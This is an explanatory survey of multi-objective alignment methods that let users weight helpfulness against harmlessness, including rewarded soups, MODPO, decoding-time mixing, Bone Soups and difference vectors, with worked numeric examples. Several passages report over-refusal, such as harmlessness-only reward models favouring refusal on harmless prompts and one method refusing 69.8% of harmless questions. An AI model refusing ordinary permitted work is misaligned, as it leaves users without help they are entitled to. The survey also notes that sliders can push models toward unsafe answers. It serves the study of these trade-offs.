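# User-chosen weights on helpfulness and harmlessness in language model alignment

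## Rewards, weights and the trade-off a user is asked to set

Developers of chat assistants want an answer to help the person who asked without helping anyone do harm, and to be true and of a sensible length. Multi-objective alignment is the branch of language-model training that gives each of these qualities its own score and a weight that sets how much the score counts. Developers usually choose the weights once, before training, but some methods let the user choose them with a slider or a short list of numbers sent along with the question. The choice is riskiest for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the fullest answer to a dangerous request is both the most useful to the person asking and the most harmful.

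### From people's choices to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then train it on worked examples of good replies, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. After that it answers in the right format, but it has not been trained on which of two passable answers people prefer. So developers show people a prompt with two answers and record which one they pick.

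From many such choices they build a reward model, a model that scores an answer for one quality. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, describe the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, attach an output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the whole until the preferred answer in each pair outscores the other. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

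P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The formula predicts that 88% of people will pick an answer that scores 2 points higher than the alternative, and that people will split evenly when the scores are equal. It uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged.

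Next the developers train the chat model against the reward model. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model that this process starts from is the reference model, and the process keeps the new model close to it by means of a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's own answers y to prompts x, π being the probability that the new model gives an answer and π_ref the probability that the reference model gives it. If the two models agree everywhere, the penalty is zero. A multiplier β, the anchor strength, sets how much the penalty counts. Without it the model drifts towards whatever text happens to fool the reward model, and its answers lose variety and quality. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward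 model and fits the chat model to people's choices directly. It keeps the reference model and β.)

Retraining every parameter of a large network takes a lot of computation. Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A layer that would multiply its input u by a large matrix W₀ instead computes W₀u + (α/r)BAu (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026, *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*). Training adjusts the two thin matrices B and A, r is their narrow dimension, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. A developer can keep dozens of variants of one model this way, and can blend them.

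### Why harmlessness gets its own score

Asking labellers only "which answer is better?" makes them combine helpfulness and harm into one judgement that can't be separated afterwards. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced an early dataset that separated the two by conversation. Crowdworkers either sought help and picked the more helpful reply, or tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Each pair of answers is therefore labelled for either helpfulness or harmfulness, but not both.

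In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers check each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, marking the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers then ranked the answers separately by helpfulness and by harmlessness, always placing safe answers above unsafe ones in the harmlessness ranking. An accurate recipe for methamphetamine would rank near the top for helpfulness and at the bottom for harmlessness. The dataset holds 361,903 comparisons for each quality. Workers agreed on 82% of the safety labels but on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness ones, so reward models trained on these rankings learn from quite noisy data.

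The successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), also grades harm by severity, across 19 categories. It has 166.8 thousand preference labels, some of which judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and some of which combine them into one verdict. Against an untuned model called Alpaca2, the model trained on separate labels won 87.4% of comparisons on helpfulness and 94.0% on harmlessness, compared with 84.3% and 88.6% for the model trained on combined verdicts. BeaverTails shows a wider gap in the same direction. In both cases, though, the runs with separate labels also used a different algorithm, which adjusts the penalty on harm during training, so some of the gain may come from the algorithm.

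A model can score well on harmlessness alone by refusing to answer. *Constitutional AI* (2022) notes that an assistant that met every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless, and reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Tanwar and Atanasova measured the effect on XSTest, which mixes requests a model should refuse with harmless ones that look alarming. Their reward models were all small. Those trained only on harmlessness data picked the right answer for 98.67% of the prompts that call for refusal and 5.76% of those that call for a reply. Those trained only on helpfulness data did the reverse, at 11.51% and 91.36%. Models trained on both kinds of data fell in between, at 86.08% and 63.91%, but nobody chose that balance and users cannot adjust it.

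### One weighted score

With two separate reward models, the compromise becomes a number. A preference vector is the list of weights that a user gives to the qualities, usually non-negative and summing to 1. For two qualities one number suffices. Call the share given to harmlessness the harmlessness weight, w. The weighted sum (linear scalarization, in most papers) is then

R(y) = (1 − w) · helpfulness(y) + w · harmlessness(y)

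and training looks for the model that maximises

average of R(y) − β × (divergence from the reference model).

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) states this objective for any number of qualities. Its safety experiments use w for the weight on helpfulness, as do Tsoi and Dönmez, so w = 0.8 in either paper means a harmlessness weight of 0.2. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the penalty from each quality's reward separately. The weighted sum of these penalised rewards is the same objective, because the weights sum to 1.

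Take a borderline question: how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. Suppose one answer gives full lock-picking instructions and scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. A second declines, suggests a locksmith, and scores 1 and 2. (The scores are invented.) The instructions have a weighted sum of 4 − 6w and the refusal has 1 + w. The two are equal at w = 3/7, about 0.43; below that the instructions win, above it the refusal does. In general the switch comes at

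w = (helpfulness lead) / (helpfulness lead + harmlessness lead)

which here is 3/(3 + 4). The formula also exposes a trap. If the harmlessness reward model happened to produce scores ten times as large, its lead would be 40 and the switch would come at 3/43, or 0.07. The same slider position would mean something quite different, so a builder has to put the rewards on a common scale before the numbers a user types can carry any stable meaning.

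The weighted sum determines which answer is preferred, but how often the trained model gives that answer also depends on β and the reference model. Rearranging the relation that Zhou and colleagues use shows that the ideal model gives each answer y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β). For example, the reference model might give the instructions 20% of the time and the refusal 80%.

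| Harmlessness weight w | Weighted sum: instructions | Weighted sum: refusal | Instructions given, β = 1 | Instructions given, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 23% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

At β = 1, the model's earlier caution weakens the effect of the user's choice, so it still refuses one time in six at w = 0. At β = 0.1, the value Tsoi and Dönmez used, the model behaves almost like a switch, and a user who lowers w from 0.5 to 0.4 goes from almost never seeing the instructions to seeing them most of the time.

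### The set of possible trade-offs

A third answer could explain that the lock's maker can supply a new key from the number stamped on the lock. If it scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, its weighted sum is 3 − 2w, the highest of the three for every w between 0.25 and 0.67. A good middle answer narrows the range of weights for which the user gets one of the extremes.

None of the three answers beats another on both scores. Together they form a Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no quality can improve without another getting worse. Researchers mostly draw the front for whole models, averaging each reward over many prompts and plotting one point per setting. Tsoi and Dönmez did this with PKU-SafeRLHF data and found, as expected, that average helpfulness rises and average harmlessness worsens as the harmlessness weight falls, with no model best at both. They trained each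 model only once, so small differences between neighbouring points could be due to chance. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) traces fronts for newer models at weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, but does not test weights near zero, where safety behaviour is most in doubt.

A weighted sum can also miss points on a front. If a fourth answer scored 2 and 1.2, no other answer would beat it on both qualities. But at every w, either the key-number answer or the refusal would have a higher weighted sum, so no slider position would select it.

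Researchers often compare whole fronts by hypervolume, the area between a front and a reference point worse than anything on it. From a reference point of 0 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, the instructions and the refusal together cover an area of 8, and adding the key-number answer raises it to 14. Hypervolume depends on the choice of reference point. It also doesn't show where the area lies, so a method can gain hypervolume entirely at the low-harmlessness end. Some papers instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so that lower is better, as *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) does.

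### Why let the user choose

Rame and colleagues argue for user-chosen weights partly on grounds of responsibility. When developers fix the trade-off before training, engineers make a choice that the people affected can neither see nor contest. Tsoi and Dönmez add that a single averaged preference hides disagreement and favours some qualities over others, even though people would weigh them differently. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate how much various qualities of an AI answer mattered to them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the answers of 1,396 of them and report ratings that varied more for safety (mean 80.5, standard deviation 25.1) than for helpfulness (mean 89.6, standard deviation 14.3).

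People may not be able to turn that opinion into a useful number. Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities only partly matched the ratings they later gave to real answers. People who prized a quality favoured models that others saw as strong on it, but their priorities did little to predict which concrete features of an answer they would reward. Personal information improved predictions of a person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone pooled together improved them by 1.11. These results weaken the claim that a slider will please users more, but they do not affect the argument about who should set the weights.

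Not every pair of qualities needs a slider. Tsoi and Dönmez found that correctness and helpfulness rise together in training, so users have no trade-off to set between them. Helpfulness and harmlessness do compete, but they warn that the control that balances the two can also push a model towards unsafe answers. They leave it to governance to decide which trade-offs a deployed system should expose.

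The more immediate obstacle is the number of training runs. Optimising the weighted sum directly takes one run per setting, and Rame and colleagues note that small changes in preference can change the best model a good deal, so the settings have to lie close together. With weights in steps of 0.1, two qualities need 11 models, three need 66 and five need 1,001. This led Rame and colleagues to train one model per quality and mix the resulting models.

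## Mixing separately trained models: rewarded soups, personalized soups and related methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model on people's choices. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) does the same with a weighted sum of several rewards. The developer fixes a preference vector, trains a model on that sum, and repeats this for each new vector. The system then serves each user the model whose preference vector is closest to the user's weights. Zhou and colleagues needed 13.8 GPU hours for each such model on helpfulness and harmlessness data. At that rate, the 11 slider positions for two qualities would take about 152 GPU hours, and the 66 settings for three qualities about 911. A developer can reduce the total by using less compute per run, or by training only a few models and mixing them.

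### A cheaper run for each setting

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues made the runs cheaper with multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). It extends plain direct preference optimisation (DPO), which can do without a separate reward model because a chat model under training already contains a score for every answer:

s(y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

An answer's score s is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with s and adjusts the chat model until the formula fits the recorded choices.

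With several qualities, s has to match the weighted sum. Suppose the data record which of two answers people found more helpful, and the developer already has a harmlessness reward model h. If s = (1 − w) · helpfulness + w · h, then the helpfulness that s implies is (s − w·h)/(1 − w), and the formula becomes

P(people find answer 1 more helpful) = σ( (s₁ − s₂)/(1 − w) − w(h₁ − h₂)/(1 − w) )

The last term is the margin. It tells the training how much of the gap between two answers harmlessness already accounts for.

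Take the filing-cabinet question again. The lock-picking instructions lead the refusal by 3 points on helpfulness, so about 95% of people call them more helpful, and they trail by 4 points on harmlessness. At w = 0.2 the margin is 0.2 × (−4)/0.8 = −1. Training settles where (s₁ − s₂)/0.8 + 1 = 3, which gives s₁ − s₂ = 1.6, exactly the gap between the two weighted sums of 2.8 and 1.2. At w = 0.5 the margin is −4 and the same sum gives s₁ − s₂ = −0.5. The model now favours the refusal, although it has seen only judgements of helpfulness, because the margin supplies the rest. (The division fails at w = 1, where plain DPO on harmlessness data does the job.)

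The developer trains h once and reuses it at every w, so each further model takes about as much compute as an ordinary DPO run, at 4.0 GPU hours rather than 13.8. Training models for eleven values of w then takes 44 GPU hours.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs at six weights from 0 to 1. To make the comparison fair, they relabelled the pairs with two existing reward models and used the same models to grade the results. MODPO's front at least matched MORLHF's at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusal is easy to learn through reinforcement learning. MODPO also did better with the original human labels and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. No people judged the answers. The method still needs one training run per weight, so a user who asks for w = 0.3 when the developer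 trained 0.2 and 0.4 gets a model trained for one of those weights instead.

### One expert per reward

In 2023, Rame and colleagues instead trained only one model per reward. Their method, rewarded soups, has three steps.

1. Start from one model that has already had its supervised fine-tuning. Train a copy of it on each reward separately. Each copy is an expert, a model fine-tuned on one reward only.
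2. Average the experts parameter by parameter, θ = Σ λᵢθᵢ, where the λᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. For two qualities this is θ = (1 − w)·θ_helpful + w·θ_harmless. The system can set the λᵢ equal to the user's weights, or try several mixes on held-out prompts and keep the one that scores best for that user.
3. Answer with the averaged model, which is the same size as a single expert and costs the same to run.

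If a parameter is 0.54 in the helpful expert and 0.46 in the harmless one, it is 0.52 in the soup for w = 0.25. Every other parameter is averaged the same way, so changing w requires no further training.

When the experts are stored as LoRA adapters, averaging their A and B matrices separately does not average their effects, because each adapter's effect is the product BA. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, with B = 2 and A = 1 in one adapter and B = 1 and A = 4 in the other, the products 2 and 4 average to 3, but the averaged factors 1.5 and 2.5 multiply to 3.75. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives an exact method, which stacks the two A matrices, places the two B matrices side by side with each multiplied by its share, and doubles α along with the rank so that α/r stays the same.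 The shares there were one half each, and for a slider they would be 1 − w and w.

### Why averaging works at all

A neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, so nothing guarantees that the average of two good networks is any good. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. One is linear mode connectivity: for every reward R_k,

R_k(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢ R_k(θᵢ)

Under the connectivity hypothesis, if the helpful expert scores 3 on helpfulness and the harmless expert scores 1, an equal mix has to score at least 2 on helpfulness. The other hypothesis, Pareto optimality, holds that the soups together cover the whole Pareto front, so that for any preference vector some soup does as well as a model trained for exactly those weights. This is a stronger claim than connectivity, since a curve can lie above the straight line between two experts and still lie below the front.

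Both hypotheses depend on the models sharing a starting point. Two networks can compute the same thing with quite different parameters, and averaging them can destroy what they compute. An attention layer, for example, multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix. Flipping the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, but an equal average of the original and flipped layers is zero. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show how easily merging can break. Experts fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to stay close to it and to each other, and Rame and colleagues note that connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch. Their proof that the hypotheses approximately hold covers only a simplified setting with quadratic rewards, so the support for real language models is experimental.

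The main language experiments used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to train two experts to summarise text, one with a reward model for completeness and the other with a reward model for factual accuracy. They compared the soups with a series of MORLHF runs by hypervolume, defined here so that lower is better. The soups scored 0.367 against MORLHF's 0.340 on news articles, about 8% worse, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts, about 1% better. The soups needed two training runs instead of a whole series.

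That is a good result for summaries, but it is little evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness. In their assistant experiments, the reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate, so the experts probably did not diverge much. Zhou and colleagues tested the conflicting pair by training one DPO expert on the harmlessness labels of BeaverTails and another on the helpfulness labels, then merging the two. They found that MODPO consistently beat the soups at both values of β.

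Connectivity can also hold for one quality and fail for another in the same pair of models. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports mixing an image-scoring reward model with the general vision-language model it came from. At intermediate mixes, accuracy on people's preferences stayed above the straight line, while accuracy on visual understanding fell below it, most when the reward model's share was small. Someone building a helpfulness slider on a soup should therefore plot harmlessness against w separately rather than infer it from the helpfulness curve.

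### Choosing experts for style

Soups also suit matters of taste. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines three dimensions, each with two opposed preferences: expertise (an answer a schoolchild can follow, or one only a PhD student in the field could), informativeness (concise or complete) and style (friendly or unfriendly). Harmlessness is not one of the dimensions. Taking one preference from each gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which six expert models can cover, one for each preference. The user picks which experts go into the soup, so each weight is in effect on or off.

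The base model was Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. Tulu-30B generated answers to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4 picked the answer that better fitted each preference. The reward models were trained on these choices, and the experts were then trained with reinforcement learning against the reward models. The strongest competing method was "prompted MORL", a single model trained on all eight combinations at once, with the wanted combination stated in its prompt.

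To compare two methods, Jang and colleagues ran 50 open-ended prompts under each of the eight combinations. A judge gave +1, 0 or −1 on each dimension, the sign of the total decided the winner, and ties were excluded. GPT-4 judged every pairing, and 24 crowdworkers provided human judgments.

| Method | Average win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Average win rate, people as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
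| Prompted MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Supervised training on all six preferences | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no extra training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF, one general reward | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Tulu-7B unchanged | 44.0% | 42.4% |

GPT-4 and the human judges disagreed about which model was best. In the direct comparison, excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the soup 53% of the time and people preferred it 44% of the time. The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had also labelled the training data. All the scores may be slightly inflated, since the team used the same 50 prompts to choose which saved version of each model to test. Still, the soup came close to a model trained on every combination, without being trained on any of them itself.

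The soup was also easier to extend. When the team added a sassy and a sarcastic style, raising the number of combinations to 16, the soup needed only two new experts, while the prompted model had to be completely retrained. GPT-4 then preferred the soup in 59% of the comparisons where it picked a winner. The drawback of tailoring answers to users' tastes was that ordinary RLHF won when GPT-4 judged only which answer was more helpful in general.

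### Mixing probabilities instead of parameters

In their image-captioning tests, Rame and colleagues found that averaging the experts' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but doubled the computation needed to run the model. Shi and colleagues developed prediction mixing into a method called multi-objective decoding and derived the correct way to combine the predictions.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multi-objective decoding runs all the experts on the text so far, raises each expert's probability to the power of its weight, and multiplies:

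mix(token) ∝ p_helpful(token)^(1−w) × p_harmless(token)^w

The system then writes the token with the highest result. Suppose that only two openings are possible, "Sure" and "Sorry". The helpful expert gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and the harmless expert gives it 0.1. At w = 0.1:

- "Sure" gets 0.8^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.650.
- "Sorry" gets 0.2^0.9 × 0.9^0.1 ≈ 0.233.
- Dividing by the total, "Sure" has a probability of about 0.74.

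At w = 0.5 the two products are 0.283 and 0.424, and the probability of "Sure" falls to 0.40. The two openings are equally likely at w ≈ 0.39. Since the system always picks the more likely token, it writes "Sure" at every setting below that and "Sorry" at every setting above it.

Multiplying works because the ideal model has the form π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β). Suppose the ideal helpful expert is raised to the power 1 − w, the ideal harmless expert is raised to the power w, and the two are multiplied. The powers of π_ref then combine into a single π_ref, and the exponents add up to the weighted sum of the rewards, divided by β. The product is exactly the model that MORLHF would have trained for that w. In the filing-cabinet example with β = 1, the odds of giving the instructions are 5.0 to 1 for the model trained at w = 0 and 0.0046 to 1 for the model trained at w = 1. Multiplying the two models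 at w = 0.5 gives odds of √(5.0 × 0.0046) = 0.15 to 1, or a probability of 13%, the same as for a model trained directly at w = 0.5.

Shi and colleagues bound the loss from mixing experts that are not ideal. If each expert's log-probabilities lie within L of the ideal expert's, and no expert, real or ideal, has a divergence of more than C from the reference model, the mix loses at most 2e^C · L of the training objective. With L = 0.1 and C = 0.5, the bound is 0.33 points. The guarantee applies to whole answers, but mixing token by token is an approximation, and they acknowledge that it may lower quality.

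In 2024 experiments with Llama 2 7B models trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, combining the models during decoding beat rewarded soups on every pair of rewards. With all three rewards weighted equally, it raised the total reward by 12.8% over merging parameters. It did worse than MORLHF when trading off harmlessness against humour. On BeaverTails data, it generally beat rewarded soups again but did slightly worse than MODPO, which had trained a separate model for each setting of the weights.

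Models combined during decoding do not need to share a starting model. They only have to divide text into the same tokens, so Shi and colleagues could combine a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one of them tuned for safety. With weights of 0.75 on the coding model, 0.1 on the safety model and 0.15 on the other chat model, the mix solved 45.1% of a set of coding problems, against 41.7% for the coding model alone, and its toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.58. With equal weights, the mix solved only 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models alone. Running two experts requires keeping two models in memory and computing with both for every token, though storing the experts as adapters on one base model saves memory.

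### How a soup misses the best model

Shi and colleagues also proved that merging parameters has no comparable guarantee. Under the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, the best model for a given preference vector may not be an average of the experts, in which case no choice of λ can produce it. Even when an average is best, its λ may differ from the user's weights.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Imagine a model with just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

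r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The expert for r₁ is at (1, 1) and the expert for r₂ is at (3, −1). For a user who weights the rewards equally, the best point is (2, −0.6), where the weighted sum is −2.6. The soup is the midpoint of the experts, (2, 0), where the weighted sum is −3.5. The second reward falls four times as steeply along y, so the best compromise is closer to its expert on that axis, and plain averaging does not account for this.

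Adjusting λ only partly helps, because every soup lies on the straight line between the experts and the optimum does not. The best soup, with 29% of the first expert and 71% of the second, reaches −2.86. If a user sets the slider to half and half and the system mixes the experts equally, the result is 0.9 points below the optimum, and about 0.26 of that loss would remain however the mix was tuned. Both rewards here are quadratic, the kind for which Rame and colleagues bounded the error, so their bound evidently allows a gap of this size.

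### Experts trained on skewed mixes

Xie and colleagues address this in Bone Soup by training each expert on a mix of rewards in which one dominates, rather than on a single reward. In the toy example, experts trained on 40/60 and 60/40 mixes sit at (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45). Their midpoint, (2, −0.58), scores −2.601, almost exactly the optimum. Averaging introduces less error because each expert's training has already partly balanced the rewards.

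For helpfulness and harmlessness, let b be the share of the dominant reward. With b = 0.7 the developer trains one expert at w = 0.3 and another at w = 0.7. The user's w no longer serves directly as the mixing coefficient, and the system has to solve for the combination of training mixes that equals the request:

share of the harmless-leaning expert = (w − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1)

For b = 0.7 this is (w − 0.3)/0.4. A request for w = 0.5 gives equal shares, and w = 0.3 gives the helpful-leaning expert alone. At w = 0.1 the share is −0.5, which means taking 1.5 times the helpful-leaning expert and subtracting half of the other. Every setting below 0.3 or above 0.7 extrapolates beyond what either expert learned, and a lower b makes the extrapolation more extreme. At b = 0.6 and w = 0, for example, the shares are 3 and −2. Extrapolation is not bad in itself, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era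 of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which performance kept improving beyond the experts. But it means that the low, risky end of the slider has the least training behind it.

Choosing b involves a compromise. If it is too close to one half, the experts are nearly alike and the slider has little effect. Xie and colleagues tried 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, running only a fifth of the training for each, and kept the value with the best hypervolume. They also moved each merged model somewhat further from the reference model, by an amount they chose using validation data.

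On helpfulness against harmlessness with Llama 2 7B, soups had a hypervolume of 1.06, multi-objective decoding 1.08 and Bone Soup 1.24, where higher is better. On how well the results tracked the requested weights, soups scored 0.84, while decoding and Bone Soup both scored 1.00. This second score probably matters more for a slider, because it suggests that moving a soup's slider sometimes failed to move the rewards in the expected order. On summaries, a method that writes the wanted rewards into the prompt had a higher hypervolume than Bone Soup, 1.23 against 1.12, but tracked the weights less well. Reward models and GPT-4 did all the grading.

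### Adding and subtracting behaviours

A soup can also be written as the reference model plus changes:

θ = θ_ref + (1 − w)(θ_helpful − θ_ref) + w(θ_harmless − θ_ref)

At w = 0.5, the mixed model includes only half of each expert's parameter changes from fine-tuning. Task arithmetic, a technique from 2022, drops the requirement that the shares sum to 1. It computes the difference between the parameters of a fine-tuned model and those of its starting point, then scales, adds or subtracts that difference.

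Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, apply this to the two qualities. They train four models with DPO from one start: a helpful one, an unhelpful one, a harmless one and a harmful one. The unhelpful and harmful models need no new data, because swapping the winner and the loser in every pair is enough. Subtracting the unhelpful model from the helpful one gives a direction for helpfulness, φ_helpful, and the other pair gives φ_harmless. The final model is

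θ = θ_base + η_helpful · φ_helpful + η_harmless · φ_harmless

They call the directions "preference vectors", which is easy to confuse with the user's list of weights, so "difference vectors" is a safer name. The two η coefficients can be set independently. A single w can't describe both, since (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give helpfulness and harmlessness equal shares but at different strengths.

Subtracting an unhelpful model adds information that the helpful model doesn't provide. On Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the two models' changes from the base was −0.71. It would have been −1 if they had moved in exactly opposite directions. Using only the helpful and harmless models, Liang and colleagues got reward-model scores of 1.45 for helpfulness and 1.27 for harmlessness on the same base. When they also subtracted the two opposite models, the scores were 2.00 and 3.25.

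| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% |
| Difference vectors, DPO experts | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Difference vectors, experts trained by reinforcement learning | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |

The last row shows how much the training algorithm matters. With experts trained by reinforcement learning, the same arithmetic produced the highest scores in the table, but also refusals to seven in ten harmless questions. Developers therefore need to check the refusal rate as well as the harmlessness score.

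In a human evaluation, at least three people ranked the answers to each question. Difference vectors won 77.5% of comparisons on helpfulness and 52.2% on harmlessness, while soups won 38.4% on helpfulness and 58.6% on harmlessness. Training took 4 hours on eight H100 processors for difference vectors and 31 hours for soups, mostly because DPO is faster than reinforcement learning.

Experts trained with DPO also vary less between training runs than those trained with reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues repeated the DPO training with three random seeds, the helpfulness directions from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.257 for reinforcement learning. A developer who retrains a reinforcement learning expert therefore can't assume that η = 0.5 will have the same effect as before.

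New qualities are easy to add, but adding them weakens the old ones. Adding directions for psychological support and honesty to a smaller 3-billion-parameter model lowered its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67, still far above the base model's −2.27.

*MEAV*, by Shahriar, Qi and colleagues at Amazon, uses a simpler version in which a single coefficient λ scales an alignment vector, the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's. They measured how often Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, gave a safe answer a higher average log-probability than an unsafe one, and found that the share rose from 53% at λ = 0 to 93% at λ = 1. Because this measure compares probabilities, a model can score well on it and still write unsafe answers.

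Their other tests showed that these vectors are hard to confine to one purpose. A vector that taught the model to answer medical questions like an expert also raised its preference for expert answers on financial questions, from 81% to 100% at λ = 0.5. At λ = −1.2, it made the model avoid both medical and financial questions. Shahriar and colleagues then looked for settings that would produce every combination of expert, general and avoidant behaviour across medicine, law and finance. They found settings for 22 of the 27 combinations, about 12 times faster than by training a model for each one. However, they counted a behaviour as achieved if it was the most common of the three. In one mix, avoidance of financial questions counted with a share of 42%, compared with 99% under joint training. If a harmlessness vector is similarly hard to confine, turning it down for one topic will weaken it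 for others.

The newest methods no longer use fixed mixing coefficients. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) describes small networks called gates that compute a separate coefficient for each layer from the text being processed. An evolutionary search finds gates that cover the Pareto front, without retraining the experts. But the same w now produces different merged parameters for different prompts, so there is no single merged model to test for each w.

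All these methods need more storage or computation as the number of settings or experts grows. A merged model serves one preference vector, so a service with many users has to keep a copy for every setting in use or rebuild the model on demand. Methods that mix models during decoding have to run every expert for every token. A single model that takes the user's weights as input along with the question avoids both problems.

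## Training one model to follow stated weights: directional preference alignment and its successors

A conditioned model is a single model that receives the preference vector as input and answers accordingly. Its developers train it on many preference vectors, so at run time a new slider position is only a different input. Methods differ in how they give the model the weights, how they train it to follow them, and which weights they use in training. The choice of training weights affects how well the model handles the two ends of the slider.

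### Directional preference alignment

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, begin with a reward model that learns from ratings instead of choices between pairs. Human labellers or GPT-4 rate each answer on several attributes, and the model learns to reproduce the ratings by regression. Training minimises the average of

Σₖ (predicted score rₖ − given rating rₖ)²

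so one network outputs a whole list of scores, r. The ratings fix the scale, so the scores of different prompts are easier to compare than those of a Bradley–Terry model, which are meaningful only as differences.

Wang and colleagues represent a user's preference as a unit vector v, which is a direction in the space of scores. The reward for an answer is vᵀr = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + …, the sum of the answer's scores r, weighted by v. Each round of training has four steps.

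1. Draw a prompt and a random direction v.
2. Write v into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and have the current model generate n answers.
3. Score the answers, compute vᵀr for each, keep the highest and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model to write the kept answer when it sees that prompt and that v.

The improved model then generates the answers for the next round.

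In a made-up example, a long summary of a play scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 62 and 30. With weights v = ⟨1, 0⟩, which count only helpfulness, the longer summary scores higher, 70 to 62. With ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩, the longer one gets 56 − 36 = 20 and the shorter one gets 49.6 − 18 = 31.6, so the model trains on the shorter one. The preferred summary changes at about ⟨0.97, −0.26⟩.

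This procedure has no anchor strength β, but n has a similar effect. If n is 16, an answer can be at most 16 times as common among the kept answers as in the model's own output. An answer the model gives 1% of the time appears in 15% of batches of 16, so training can reinforce only behaviour the model already shows occasionally.

### What a unit vector implies

The coordinates of a preference vector usually sum to 1, but in a unit vector their squares sum to 1 instead. If a user sets one coordinate to 0.1, the other is therefore √(1 − 0.01) = 0.995, whereas with ordinary weights it would be 0.9. Equal importance is ⟨0.71, 0.71⟩. Dividing each coordinate by the sum of the two gives the equivalent ordinary weights, so a harmlessness coordinate of 0.1 corresponds to w = 0.1/1.095 = 0.09, and a coordinate of 0.3 to w = 0.24. A limit set on one scale will be wrong if it is enforced on the other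 without this conversion.

Rescaling v does not change which of 16 answers scores highest, so the difference in scale does not matter here. It would matter in a method with a β, because using the direction ⟨0.71, 0.71⟩ instead of the weights ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩ makes every reward 1.41 times as large, which has the same effect as dividing β by 1.41.

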